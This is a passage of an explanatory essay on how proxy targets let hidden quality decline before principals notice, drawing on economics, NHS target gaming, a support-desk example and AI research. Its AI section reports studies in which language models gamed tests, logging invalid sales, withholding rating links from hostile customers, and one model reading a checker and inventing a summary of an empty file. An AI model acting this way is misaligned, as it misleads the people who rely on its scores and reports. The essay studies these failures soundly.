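# Delayed detection of quality failures under delegated numerical targets

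## Targets, hidden quality and the time before anyone notices

People who delegate work often set a numerical target and then check only that number. The parts of the work that the number doesn't measure can get worse while the number holds steady or improves. Those who set the target then tend to learn of the decline from complaints by affected customers, patients or users, sometimes years after it began. Economists, public administration scholars and AI researchers have each studied parts of this process, mostly under different names.

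Much of the vocabulary comes from economics and law. The *principal* is the person or body that delegates work and bears the result, such as a software company that hires people to answer its customers' questions. The *agent* does the delegated work. It can be a person, such as one of the company's support workers, a whole unit, such as a hospital that treats patients for a health ministry, or an AI system. Lawyers use the words more narrowly. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, quotes the standard American restatement of agency law, under which both sides must agree that the agent will act for the principal and subject to the principal's control. Economists focus more on the costs of delegation and on the fact that the agent usually knows how the work went while the principal sees only some of it.

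A *proxy target* is a number that the principal tells the agent to reach, as a substitute for what the principal really wants. The Portland newspaper *The Oregonian* set one when it told its beat reporters to post to its website at least three times a day, according to internal documents described in Wharton's online magazine, Knowledge at Wharton. *Hidden quality* is the part of the result that matters to the principal but isn't in the target, which at the newspaper would include the accuracy of the posts. A *quality failure* is a fall in hidden quality that the principal would correct if it knew, as an editor would after learning that reporters had stopped checking names.

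*Specification gaming* means meeting the stated target in a way that defeats its purpose. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) give the example of a student who copies a classmate's homework and gets the right answers without learning anything. Most of their other examples involve machines. In one, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The system learned to flip the red block upside down. Krakovna and colleagues attribute this to how the task was specified, not to a flaw in the learning algorithm. They define the term without reference to intent, so it covers both the student and the robot arm.

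### Goodhart's law

The British economist Charles Goodhart argued in 1975 that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes", as Goodhart (2006) words it. He had central banks in mind. Thomas and Uminsky (2020) recount in *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* that several central banks targeted a measure of the money supply that had tracked inflation, and that in most cases the link with inflation then broke down. The most quoted version, that a measure which becomes a target stops being a good measure, is a later paraphrase by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern.

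Goodhart's own wording describes a tendency, and the claim is best kept that weak. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) studies mathematically how the effect depends on the gap between the measure and the goal. It constructs a case where very large gaps are not especially rare (a "heavy-tailed" gap) and pushing on the measure leads to over-optimisation. A target can also achieve what it was set to do. In the early 2000s the English health service tied managers' reputations and jobs to published targets, a regime that Bevan and Hood (2006) examine in *What's Measured Is What Matters*. In 2002, 23 per cent of patients spent more than four hours in hospital emergency departments. By the spring of 2004 the reported share was 5.3 per cent, and government auditors found evidence that patients were more satisfied as a result. A principal looking at figures like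 these has some reason to trust them, which is part of the difficulty in detecting quality failures.

### A support desk

A hypothetical support worker has 480 minutes in a working day. Solving a customer's ticket properly takes 24 minutes. Closing it with a stock reply takes 8 and, for simplicity, is assumed not to solve the customer's problem at all. The worker can therefore solve 20 tickets in a day, close 60 without solving any, or do a mix of both. The manager sees only the number of tickets closed.

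Measured by closed tickets, a day of 60 useless stock replies looks three times as good as a day of 20 solved problems. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) formally define a proxy as "unhackable" if raising the expected score on it can never lower the expected score on the true objective. The number of closed tickets doesn't meet this definition, because a worker can raise it from 20 to 60 by sending only stock replies, which cuts the number of solved problems from 20 to zero. Even a conscientious worker has to send some stock replies to meet a daily target above 20.

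When a worker reports meeting the target, any of four situations described by Bevan and Hood could apply at the desk. Everything may be fine. The tickets may be fine while something the manager does not count, such as the phone line, has badly deteriorated. The worker may be closing tickets without helping anyone. Or the worker may have missed the target and padded the figures, perhaps by opening and closing tickets that no customer sent. Bevan and Hood argue that a controller who does not know what kind of agents it is dealing with cannot use the reported figures to tell these situations apart.

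More measurement helps only where there is something usable to measure. Bevan and Hood borrow a distinction between "dials", which give a reliable reading, and "tin openers", which only show where to start looking. Waiting times are close to being dials, while hospital death rates are tin openers that can raise false alarms and miss real problems. Much of what matters has no usable data, so the principal has to wait for information from elsewhere. *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?*, their companion article in the BMJ, includes the clinical quality of much of health care among the things without usable data.

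### From the first bad reply to a recognised pattern

The *detection delay* is the time from the start of a quality failure to the principal's recognition of it. Let the failure begin at time $t_0$. Someone suffers harm from it at $t_1$, someone reports it where the principal can hear at $t_2$, and the principal recognises a pattern at $t_3$. The delay is then

$$t_3 - t_0 = (t_1 - t_0) + (t_2 - t_1) + (t_3 - t_2).$$

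Suppose that on 1 March the worker starts sending a stock reply to everyone who asks how to export old invoices. One customer does not need her invoices until her accountant asks for them on 10 April, 40 days later. The instructions fail each time she tries them, and she complains on 24 April, after another 14 days. The manager gets a few complaints every week and assumes hers is one of the usual ones. He does not notice until 5 June, 42 days later, that a dozen of the complaints concern tickets marked as closed. The count of closed tickets looked healthy throughout the 96-day delay. At ten stock replies per working day, nearly 700 customers have received one by 5 June.

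The time between failure and harm depends mostly on the work itself. Bevan and Hood relay a case from a parliamentary committee in which a major hospital met its waiting-time target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which no target covered. Staff incident forms for the affected patients showed that 25 people lost their vision over two years, which is probably an undercount. The waiting-time figures would have promptly shown a delay for a new patient, but would not have shown that a follow-up patient's sight was slowly getting worse.

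After a failure harms a customer, somebody still has to report it. The customer may blame herself, give up, move to a competitor, or complain to her friends rather than to the company. Sometimes the agent also controls how complaints are collected, as when a support worker decides who receives the satisfaction survey. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tests for this behavior in language models acting as customer-service agents. The models are instructed to give each customer a link for rating the service, and the paper compares how often a model leaves out the link for a belligerent customer and for a friendly one. If the belligerent customer gets the link less often, the paper counts the difference as gaming. A company relying on those ratings would then miss some of the complaints it most needed to see.

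Even when reports of poor quality arrive, it can take a long time for anyone to see a pattern in them, because they mix with routine complaints and may pass through several layers of management. The principal may also not be looking very hard. Bevan and Hood found no systematic audit of the English health figures, even though much of the data came from the same organisations that the figures rated, and they suggest that people at the centre had reasons not to look for bad news about their own successes. For 2004/05, the official share of emergency patients seen within four hours was 96 per cent, but it was 77 per cent in a patient survey. Patients can misremember how long they waited, so the survey does not prove the official figure wrong, but a gap of 19 points deserved an explanation. Separately, auditors reported in 2001 that nine hospital trusts had wrongly adjusted their waiting lists,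 three of them for about three years or more. Five of the nine cases came to light only after pressure from outsiders.

The harm continues after someone notices the failure, until they have diagnosed and corrected it. The manager who has spotted a dozen odd complaints does not yet know why the tickets went wrong, and his best evidence may be notes the worker wrote. When he finds out, he has to reopen old tickets as well as change how the desk handles new ones, because some customers who got the useless reply in May have not yet needed their invoices.

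### Three causes behind the same figure

In June, the manager has a met target and a pile of complaints, and there are three possible explanations. The worker may have gamed the target deliberately, sending a stock reply they knew was useless to make the number. They may equally have taken the target as the manager's own statement of what mattered, and shortened every answer in the honest belief that this was the job. Or the fault may be accidental. If a software update moved the export menu, careful instructions that used to work would now be wrong, even though nobody had changed how they work and tickets still closed at the usual rate.

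Writers on the health service define gaming differently. A Dr Foster report on performance data, summarised by National Health Executive, separates "tunnel vision", meaning too much attention to whatever is measured, from "gaming", meaning wilful manipulation of the data. Bevan and Hood define gaming more broadly to include letting performance slip where targets do not apply, so they count the eye hospital as a case of it. But the hospital may well have reported its waiting times for new patients truthfully, and the managers who moved the appointments may have thought they were following the ministry's priorities. The narrower definition seems more useful for anyone trying to correct a failure. A manager can discipline a worker who manipulates the data, but if the worker was honestly trying to meet the target, discipline won't solve the problem and the target needs changing.

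All of these causes appear in the English evidence. At the nine trusts with wrongly adjusted waiting lists, they ranged from junior staff following an established but incorrect procedure to what looked like deliberate manipulation. Spot checks at 41 trusts in 2002 found reporting errors in at least one indicator at 19 of them, and evidence of deliberate misreporting of waiting lists at three. Treating every wrong figure as a lie would have meant accusing many trusts without evidence. The children's heart surgery unit at Bristol, where mortality was very high in the 1990s, failed without gaming. It did not try to hide its results, and the official inquiry said the story was not one of bad people. Bevan and Hood point out that such deaths would not have damaged a hospital's rating under the later targets either.

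Telling the causes apart requires evidence from outside the target. A fall in quality that starts when the target is introduced suggests gaming or shifted effort, while one that starts with a software release suggests a fault. Bunching at the threshold can also be a clue. In a third of English ambulance trusts, investigators found evidence that staff had "corrected" response times to meet the eight-minute target, and where this happened the records could show a spike at eight minutes with few responses just after it. Bunching alone does not prove that staff altered the records, because people also hurry to meet deadlines, and some hospitals brought in extra staff for the weeks when the ministry was measuring.

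One cause can also turn into another. Bevan and Hood worry about a kind of Gresham's law, in which honest agents see that honesty puts them at a disadvantage and start to game the target. A support worker who is reprimanded for solving only 20 tickets, while a colleague is praised for sending 60 stock replies, may start sending stock replies too.

### AI systems as agents

An AI system that someone trains or judges by a score fits this description. The developer or the company deploying it is the principal, and the system is the agent. The score is the proxy target, and it comes from an *evaluator*, which may be a human rater, a test suite or another model. Whatever the evaluator does not check is hidden quality. Thomas and Uminsky note that training a deep learning model usually means adjusting it to improve a numerical measure, so the measure is a target by definition. The same problem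 arises when people give instructions to a finished system. Kolt discusses a user who tells an AI agent to make $1 million on a retail platform from a $100,000 investment, and asks which limits on its conduct the user has left unsaid. Trained models differ from employees in important ways, such as having no wages to protect, but the principal faces the same gap between the score and the quality of the work.

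Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues ran eight tests of this kind on leading models, including Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4, and every model gamed a majority of them at least some of the time. In the sales test, a model short of its quota on the last day of the quarter could reach it only by logging invalid sales, such as a colleague's. In another test, a model had to summarise an article whose file was empty. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the checking program, which looked only for an answer in the right format, and then invented a summary, which is hard to describe as an accident. Other failures will be harder to classify. Training may have pulled a model towards whatever its raters rewarded, or an update may have broken something that no test covers, and in both cases the score can stay the same. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues count an action as gaming if it scores well and developers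 or users did not intend it, whatever the model's reasons. They concede that some of their settings may contain ambiguities they missed, so that a model could not easily have known what they wanted, but add that in most settings at least one model rarely gamed.

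## How a target draws effort away from quality

If the support worker solves $p$ tickets at 24 minutes each and sends $s$ stock replies at 8 minutes each, a full day means $24p + 8s = 480$, while the manager counts only $p + s$. When the manager sets a target of $T$ closed tickets, somewhere between 20 and 60, the most that the worker can solve while still reaching it is

$$p = \frac{60 - T}{2}.$$

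Solving one fewer ticket frees enough time for three stock replies, a net gain of two closed tickets. To meet a target of 30, the worker can therefore solve only 15 tickets instead of 20 and has to send 15 stock replies. The score rises by 50 per cent while the number of solved problems falls by 25 per cent. A target of 40 doubles the score but leaves only 10 tickets solved. For every two tickets the manager adds to the target above 20, one fewer is solved, even if the worker solves as many as the target allows.

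Below 20 there is no such conflict. Suppose a worker had been spending 360 minutes a day on tickets and solving 15. A target of 20 could get five more customers an answer by using two hours of the worker's slack. Courty, Heinrich and Marschke (2011) write in *Setting the Standards*, a study of American job-training programmes, that raising a standard makes people work harder to meet it, but large or incessant increases may lead them to give up or look for unproductive ways to raise their scores. They would set the standard at what a representative worker achieves with the effort that the base wage normally buys. A factory can find that level with a time-and-motion study. A manager who had timed the support desk would know that nobody can solve 30 tickets there in a day, and would take a report of 30 as a warning. But such studies are practical in only a few occupations, mostly manual ones,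 so most managers don't know what target would be equivalent to 20 for their own staff.

A target can also shift effort from some customers to others without any of the work being done badly. Courty and colleagues discuss caseworkers who are scored on the share of their clients who find jobs. Caseworkers can often tell which applicants would find work without help, but the people who designed the score can't. The applicants who would most improve the score don't necessarily gain the most from training, so caseworkers spend too much effort on easy cases and too little on hard ones. The support worker could similarly pick out the password resets and leave the billing disputes in the queue. A manager who inspected a sample of closed tickets would find nothing wrong, because every closed ticket would have been solved.

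### Tasks that compete for the same effort

The best-known economic treatment of the problem is Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). Earlier models mostly gave the agent a single task, and the main reason to limit performance pay in them was that it exposes a cautious worker to bad luck. This left economists puzzled about why so many employees get a fixed wage even when their output is easy to count. Holmstrom and Milgrom's answer is that most jobs contain several tasks, and that pay for one also draws attention away from the others.

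In their two-task version, the agent chooses efforts $t_1$ and $t_2$ at a private cost $C(t_1, t_2)$, and the principal receives a benefit $B(t_1, t_2)$. Only the first task is measured, and the measure equals $t_1$ plus random noise. The agent earns a fixed sum plus $\alpha$ per unit of the measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom also assume that the agent does some of the second task unpaid, as a teacher paid by test scores might still teach pupils to think for themselves.

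The agent adds effort on the first task until a little more would cost exactly $\alpha$. On the second task the agent stops where a little more would begin to be a burden. If the tasks compete, an extra hour on the first makes the next hour on the second more tiring. So when the principal raises $\alpha$, the agent works more on the first task, finds that the second has become a burden, and cuts it back. The best rate for the principal is

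$$\alpha = \frac{B_1 - B_2\,\dfrac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}}{1 + r\sigma^2\left(C_{11} - \dfrac{C_{12}^2}{C_{22}}\right)}.$$

The subscripts stand for derivatives. $B_1$ and $B_2$ are the value to the principal of a little more effort on each task, and $C_{12}/C_{22}$ is how much unmeasured work the agent drops for each extra unit of measured work. The denominator accounts for the older concern about luck, where $r$ is the agent's dislike of risk and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. If the agent doesn't mind risk, $r$ is zero, the denominator is 1, and the best rate is the gain on the first task minus the loss on the second. If $B_1$ and $B_2$ are both 1 and the agent drops half a unit of unmeasured work for each extra unit of measured work, the best rate is 0.5. If the agent drops a full unit, it is zero. The rate can even be negative, as in the half-for-one case when $B_2$ is more than twice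 $B_1$. If the tasks help each other ($C_{12}$ below zero), rewarding the measured task also brings more work on the other, so the principal should pay a higher rate.

Holmstrom and Milgrom consider a home renovation in which the homeowner can check whether the builder finishes on time, but can't measure attention to detail or helpful advice, and a job with neither is worthless. The builder is content to do a certain amount of work for a fixed price and has no preference about how to divide it. Under these assumptions the best contract has no bonus for finishing on time, even when the builder doesn't mind risk. With a fixed price the builder will divide the time as the homeowner asks, but with even a tiny bonus for punctuality the builder would spend all of it on finishing on time. This would explain why home renovation contracts seldom reward timely completion and commercial construction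 contracts often do, since commercial buyers find it easier to specify and monitor quality.

That sudden switch depends on assuming that the builder cares only about money and tiredness, and that an hour on one activity is a perfect substitute for an hour on the other. A builder with some professional pride would let quality slip gradually, and a small bonus might then be worth having. The milder conclusion, that performance pay for one task becomes less attractive the harder it is to measure competing tasks, doesn't require these assumptions.

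Some patterns in real contracts fit this argument. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite research on electronics companies, which found that the difficulty of measuring an individual's sales best predicted whether a company employed its own sales staff or used independent representatives. They also compare fast-food franchisees, who own their outlets, with managers of company-owned outlets. Franchisees paid royalties of at most 10 per cent of sales and kept the rest, while the managers typically had no explicit incentive pay. Their explanation is that a franchisee who neglects the restaurant's long-term value bears the loss, whereas a salaried manager with a large sales bonus would not. This evidence shows which contracts companies choose, but it doesn't directly show that quality falls when they choose differently.

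Hiring people who care about quality can be an alternative to weakening incentives. *The Value of Non-Value-Maximizing Managers* (2026) analyses a company that wants both profit and social impact and can measure profit better. Its best choice may be a manager who cares more about impact than the investors do, because the company can then tie pay closely to profit without drawing the manager away from impact. Similarly, a support desk could try to hire people who hate leaving a customer without an answer, and pay them by the ticket. However, the desk's manager would have to recognise such people at the interview, and any applicant can claim to be one.

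### A score that points in the wrong direction

A score can waste value even if the tasks don't compete. Gibbons (2001) sets out a compact model of this in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, drawing on work that includes Feltham and Xie (1994) and Baker (2002). Thiele (2007), in *Performance Measurement in Multi-Task Agencies*, credits Feltham and Xie with showing how an imperfect measure misdirects effort. Baker, in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, describes a measure by how far it distorts effort and how much risk it carries.

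The agent chooses two efforts, $a = (a_1, a_2)$. Their value to the principal is $f \cdot a = f_1a_1 + f_2a_2$, where $f$ gives the worth of a unit of each effort. The score is $g \cdot a = g_1a_1 + g_2a_2$, where $g$ gives the amount a unit of each effort adds to the score. Effort costs the agent $\tfrac{1}{2}|a|^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(a_1^2 + a_2^2)$. The principal pays a salary plus a bonus $b$ for each point of the score. Neither side minds risk, so random noise can be ignored.

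The agent maximises $b\,(g \cdot a) - \tfrac{1}{2}|a|^2$ and therefore chooses $a = bg$. A bigger bonus makes the agent work harder but leaves the mix of work exactly as it was, because that mix depends only on $g$. Principal and agent together gain

$$S(b) = b\,(f \cdot g) - \tfrac{1}{2}b^2|g|^2,$$

which is largest at

$$b^* = \frac{f \cdot g}{|g|^2}.$$

Putting this bonus back into the formula gives

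$$S(b^*) = \frac{(f \cdot g)^2}{2|g|^2} = \tfrac{1}{2}|f|^2\cos^2\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $f$ and $g$. If the principal could simply dictate the work, the best choice would be $a = f$, with a gain of $\tfrac{1}{2}|f|^2$. The share of the attainable gain that survives is therefore $\cos^2\theta$.

Suppose accuracy and speed are equally valuable but the score counts only speed. With speed listed first, $f = (1,1)$ and $g = (1,0)$. The angle between them is 45 degrees, and the best bonus is 1, which yields a gain of 0.5 out of a possible 1. At 30 degrees the principal and agent would keep three quarters of the possible gain, and at 60 degrees only a quarter. Half is also lost in the opposite case, where one activity is useless but still counts towards the score, with $f = (1,0)$ and $g = (1,1)$. The best bonus there is only 0.5, because half of the effort it induces goes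 to the useless activity.

If the second activity does as much harm as the first does good, $f$ becomes $(1,-1)$, the two lists are at right angles, and the best bonus is zero. Gibbons quotes a real case of a score that rewarded harmful work. The American retailer Sears paid its car-repair mechanics according to the profit on the repairs customers authorised, and mechanics misled customers into authorising unnecessary ones. California officials prepared to close Sears's repair shops across the state, and Sears abolished the scheme in 1992.

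In this model the costs of the two efforts add up, so working on speed doesn't make accuracy any harder. Gibbons points out that this leaves out the potentially important case in which activities compete for attention. The missing half of the value in the speed example is accuracy that the agent never supplied, because the pay doesn't reward it and the agent does nothing for free. Under a fixed salary this agent would not work at all, so introducing the score improves matters, and a principal who compared quality before and after would see no decline. A fall in hidden quality requires something more, such as the unpaid effort in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, which the bonus crowds out. This matters for detection because customers are more likely to notice that a service has become worse than that it was never as good as it could have been.

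The model also implies that a number's past correlation with the desired outcome is not enough reason to make it a target. Gibbons, following Baker, gives the example of a division's earnings and its company's share price, which may be highly correlated because both rise and fall with the business cycle. A manager paid on earnings still has reason to neglect anything that pays off later. At the support desk, closed tickets and solved problems both drop on days when few customers write in. Years of records would show the two moving together, but the manager could not learn from them what workers do once closing tickets is the goal.

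Both models use a bonus that grows steadily with the score, whereas many principals set a threshold. Gibbons notes that an agent paid for passing a threshold has no incentive to continue after passing it. This can protect hidden quality. A worker with a target of 30 closed tickets has no reason to close another and can still solve 15 of the 30, while a worker paid per closed ticket earns most by sending 60 stock replies.

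### Pushing harder on an incomplete score

In the support-desk example, the number of solved problems falls as soon as the target exceeds 20. In other cases, a principal may see real improvement first and harm only later. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies when this must happen. The paper describes a human who gives a goal to a robot, but the mathematics would apply equally to a very determined employee.

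The human cares about $L$ attributes of the world, but the robot's goal includes only some of them. More of any attribute is always better for the human, but resources limit the total. The robot keeps increasing the attributes in its goal as far as that limit allows. If it settles in a final state, every omitted attribute must be at its lowest possible level. Otherwise the robot could reduce an omitted attribute further, use the freed resources to increase one in its goal, and score higher.

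The lowest possible level might still be tolerable. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem adds two conditions. One is that a large enough change in any direction ends in a state that is either impossible or worse than the human would accept. The other is that at least one unmentioned attribute can fall very far. Under both conditions, pursuing any incomplete goal to the end pushes the human's welfare below any given level. This usually happens because of diminishing returns. Taking the first resources from an abundant attribute does little harm and a lot of good elsewhere, but each further transfer does more harm and less good, and the robot's goal includes no reason to stop.

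Their example is a system that recommends content to users. Its designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The true value is the sum of these four attributes, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The system's goal includes only revenue and engagement. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1, diversity and well-being start at 7, and the system shifts resources evenly from the second pair to the first.

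| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The score rises at every step, but the true value rises from 16 to 20, falls back to 16 and then drops to 14.1. The score gains only 1 per cent during that last drop. A designer who checked the true value early on would have found the system working well. AI developers who train a model against an imitation of human raters face the same question of when to stop.

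The assumptions can fail in several ways. The damage may have a limit. In the table it stops at 14.1, because pushing diversity below zero would free no more resources, and a support worker likewise can't solve fewer than zero tickets. Returns may not diminish. If the true value is $s_1 + s_2$ and resources limit that same sum to 10, a robot that optimizes only $s_1$ can keep taking from $s_2$ without changing the total. The resource limit may also change, as when better software lets the support worker solve a ticket in 12 minutes instead of 24. Many agents don't pursue a goal to the end. The theorem doesn't establish how soon the harm comes, so an employee who stops at a modest target may never get near the downward part of the curve.

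Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that either of two changes to the setup can prevent the loss. In the first, the robot must leave every unmentioned attribute as it found it, so any gain in the score is a real gain. In the second, the human looks at the state of the world at regular intervals and replaces the goal, each time naming the attributes that matter most at that point. For the second, they also assume that the robot doesn't waste resources and doesn't change the world too quickly for people to react. The human in their model sees the whole state at each check, including everything the goal leaves out, whereas a principal like the manager of the support desk learns about hidden quality 96 days late.

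A score can mislead even when it leaves nothing out. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) considers a score that is correct except for a small reward for an intermediate step. In its example, reaching the real goal earns a large reward $M$, but the system must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state before it can earn $M$ again. Staying at the intermediate step earns $M/20$ every period, a higher average than pursuing the goal gives, so a system that maximises its average score stays there and never goes further. A support worker who earned a point for each clarifying question might likewise keep customers answering questions.

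### Evidence from workplaces

Paying for output can work as intended. Gibbons mentions Edward Lazear's study of a company that switched its car windscreen installers from salaries to piece rates, or payment per unit produced. Output rose, partly because people worked harder and partly because the new pay attracted and kept workers who did well under it. Gibbons treats this as an exception because few jobs are as narrow and as easy to monitor as fitting windscreens.

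Tasks also compete for effort in real work. Thiele reports on the business school at the University of Rochester, which changed its evaluation and rewards in the early 1990s to improve teaching. Teaching got significantly better and research output declined. The school's earlier research output had depended partly on faculty putting less effort into teaching, and the new rewards shifted effort back. Both changes were visible enough to count, so the school could at least find out how much research it had lost.

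Factory work is closer to the support desk. In *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2013) ran a field experiment in Chinese factories in which workers received a piece-rate bonus for quantity. The data cover 126 workers and more than 2,200 observations. Management saw only quantity, but Hong and colleagues hired inspectors to check quality secretly. Workers whose base pay was a flat wage produced much more under the bonus, and the quality of their work fell sharply. Workers whose base pay was already a piece rate produced only slightly more, with no effect on quality. In the version published in 2018, the trade of quality for quantity was statistically significant only in the flat-wage group.

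The difference probably arose because the bonus changed much less for people who already earned more by producing more. Their quality may have fallen when the factory first paid them by the piece, long before any inspector arrived, and an experiment that adds a further bonus can't detect such a fall. The evidence for the flat-wage workers is more direct, and the factory probably couldn't have obtained it alone, since its own figures showed only that the bonus had raised production.

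In contrast, Al-Ubaydli, Andersen and colleagues (2012), in *Carrots that Look Like Sticks*, found in laboratory and field experiments that piece rates can bring both higher quantity and higher quality than comparable fixed wages. Their explanation is that workers take the piece rate as a sign that someone is checking quality, and so work carefully. Workers usually don't know how well an employer can check, but an employer who pays by the piece would be foolish not to. In the 2015 journal version, they say the evidence is mixed for the standard prediction that piece rates lead workers to neglect quality.

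The two sets of findings are compatible if the outcome depends on whether workers believe their work will be inspected. People new to a job have to guess whether anyone will check their work, and how they are paid is one of their few clues. People who have spent years in a factory probably know. If so, the good effect in Al-Ubaydli's experiments would end once workers had tried careless work and seen no consequences. A support worker might answer every ticket properly in the first week because the manager seems likely to read the replies. By the third month, after a few hurried replies have passed without comment, the worker would have good reason to think otherwise, and the target would start to draw effort away from quality, as Holmstrom and Milgrom describe.

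This account also fits the mixed results of the English waiting-time targets. At the eye hospital, new and follow-up patients needed the same clinics, just as proper solutions and stock replies take up the same working time. Some hospitals brought in extra staff for the weeks of measurement, which temporarily raised capacity without taking effort away from other patients. The theory gives no reason to expect harm from a target that permanently adds resources. If resources are fixed and the score rises by half, the principal should ask what work was dropped to achieve this.

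## When the consequences arrive after the review

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the unmeasured task never produces a number the principal could use, but many jobs eventually do. A careless answer at the support desk can lead to a complaint weeks later, and a careless loan to a default years later. By then the principal has usually reviewed the work and paid for it.

### What a monthly review misses

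Suppose that a support worker's bad replies in one month will eventually cause 90 complaints, and that the worker sends these replies at an even rate. Each complaint follows its reply after an exponential delay with a mean of 30 days, which means that a complaint still to come is always as likely to arrive tomorrow as it was on the first day. After $t$ days, a share $1 - e^{-t/30}$ of the complaints has arrived. At the end of the month, that share is 63 per cent for replies from the first day and almost nothing for replies from the last. The average over the month is

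$$\frac{1}{30}\int_0^{30}\left(1 - e^{-t/30}\right)dt = e^{-1} \approx 0.37.$$

The manager therefore sees about 33 of the 90 complaints. If he waits another 30 days before judging the month's work, he sees 69, and if he waits another 60 days, he sees 82. More frequent reviews make the problem worse if each one covers only the latest work. A weekly review would catch 11 per cent of the complaints that the week's work will cause, while a quarterly review would catch 68 per cent of the quarter's.

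Monthly complaint totals are also a poor guide to when the bad work happened. If the worker sends bad replies at this rate for three months and then stops, the desk receives 33, 69 and 82 complaints in those months, not counting any that would have come anyway. In the fourth month, when every reply is good, it still receives about 54, more than in the first. A manager who had just replaced the worker might blame the successor. To avoid this, the manager has to match each complaint to the date of the reply that caused it.

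### A bank employee with two tasks

After the financial crisis of 2007–08, regulators blamed bonuses and commissions that rewarded new business before anyone could tell whether it was sound. Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp (2015), in *Regulating Deferred Incentive Pay*, model a bank employee who must both win business and check it. The employee chooses how hard to look for deals, which determines the chance of winning one, and a level of diligence $\mu$ between 0 and 1, at a private cost $c(\mu)$. Diligence could mean checking whether a borrower can repay or whether a pension suits the customer.

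The bank sees immediately whether the employee has won a deal, but it never sees the employee's diligence. It can only observe whether something bad has happened yet, such as a default or a customer cancelling an unsuitable policy. Deals come in two kinds that look identical on the first day. With probability $\mu$ a deal goes bad at a low rate $\lambda_L$, and otherwise it goes bad at a higher rate $\lambda_H$.

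The bank may pay a bonus at any date and make it depend on everything that has happened by then. If it promises $b$ at time $T$ on condition that nothing bad has happened, the employee chooses the diligence at which

$$b\,e^{-r_A T}\left(e^{-\lambda_L T} - e^{-\lambda_H T}\right) = c'(\mu).$$

The right-hand side is the cost of slightly more diligence. The bracket is the extra chance of collecting the bonus if the deal is of the safer kind, and $r_A$ is the rate at which the employee discounts future money. At $T = 0$ the bracket is zero, so a bonus paid on signing doesn't increase diligence, however large it is. Waiting makes the employee more likely to collect the bonus on the safer kind of deal than on the other. But the employee is more impatient than the bank, perhaps because individuals find it harder to borrow, so a later bonus also has to be larger to be worth the same to the employee.

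When deals are easy to win, the bank does best with a single delayed bonus. An employee who expects to earn it already has a reason to go looking for business. The bank adds a bonus on signing only if deals are hard enough to win and it wants fairly little diligence, namely

$$\mu < \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{\Delta_r}{\Delta_\lambda}\right),$$

where $\Delta_r$ is the gap between the employee's discount rate and the bank's, and $\Delta_\lambda = \lambda_H - \lambda_L$. If the first gap is a third of the second, $\mu$ must be below one third.

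Winning deals and checking them don't compete for effort here, unlike the tasks of Holmstrom and Milgrom's builder. Winning deals doesn't make checking them harder, and the reward for diligence even makes winning them more attractive. Diligence is costly to reward only because the evidence about it arrives late.

### When a regulator makes the bank wait

Suppose a regulator forbids the bank to pay any bonus before a certain date. (A clawback, which lets the bank recover a bonus already awarded, has the same effect in this model as long as the employee can't spend the money until the clawback period ends.) Hoffmann and colleagues find that this rule makes employees more careful in some cases but less careful in others, even though more of their pay now depends on how their deals turn out.

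If the bank had been paying a bonus on signing, the rule forces it to pay that bonus later, and the bank then makes the payment depend on how the deal has gone. The bonus now rewards checking deals as well as winning them, so diligence rises.

If deals are easy to win, however, the bank was already paying a single delayed bonus on the date that suited it best. Without the rule, a bank that wanted more diligence would have offered a larger bonus and paid it sooner. A longer compulsory delay makes high diligence especially expensive, so the bank settles for less. As the delay grows, diligence keeps falling until the expected bonus is barely enough to keep the employee looking for business. Beyond that point, a longer delay forces the bank to promise a larger bonus, and because that bonus depends on the outcome, diligence starts to rise again. A long enough delay would make the line of business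 unprofitable.

The rule is thus more promising for a salesperson in a competitive market than for someone who mostly processes applications from customers who would have come anyway. It is also more likely to backfire at a bank that keeps loans on its books than at one that sells them, because the first bank already has a strong reason to want diligence. These differences depend on the bank redesigning its contracts in response to the rule, so someone who looked only at the employee and assumed the rest of the contract would stay the same would miss them.

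### What waiting adds to the evidence

The same economists study the timing of pay more generally in *Only Time Will Tell* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, 2021). An agent acts once, and the evidence about the action arrives over time in any form, such as defaults, sales figures or annual reviews. They measure the evidence by a *likelihood ratio*, which compares how probable the record so far would be after careful work and after careless work. Their 2019 working paper of the same title writes it as

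$$L = 1 - \frac{P(\text{record} \mid \text{careless})}{P(\text{record} \mid \text{careful})}.$$

$L$ is zero if the record is equally likely from a careful or a careless agent. It approaches 1 as the record becomes nearly impossible for a careless agent, and it is negative if a careless agent is more likely to produce the record. If the agent doesn't mind risk and the principal can't impose fines, the best contract pays only for the record with the highest $L$ at the chosen date, because a pound promised for that record gives the most incentive. That highest value, $I(t)$, is the informativeness of the evidence at time $t$. It never falls, even if each new signal is noisier than the one before, because the principal keeps the earlier evidence and can ignore new signals that add nothing to it.

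The best record a loan can have is that it hasn't defaulted. Suppose careful loans default at a constant rate of 5 per cent a year and careless ones at 20 per cent. After three years, 86 per cent of the careful loans and 55 per cent of the careless ones haven't defaulted, which gives an informativeness of $1 - 0.55/0.86 = 0.36$. After $t$ years, the informativeness is $I(t) = 1 - e^{-0.15t}$.

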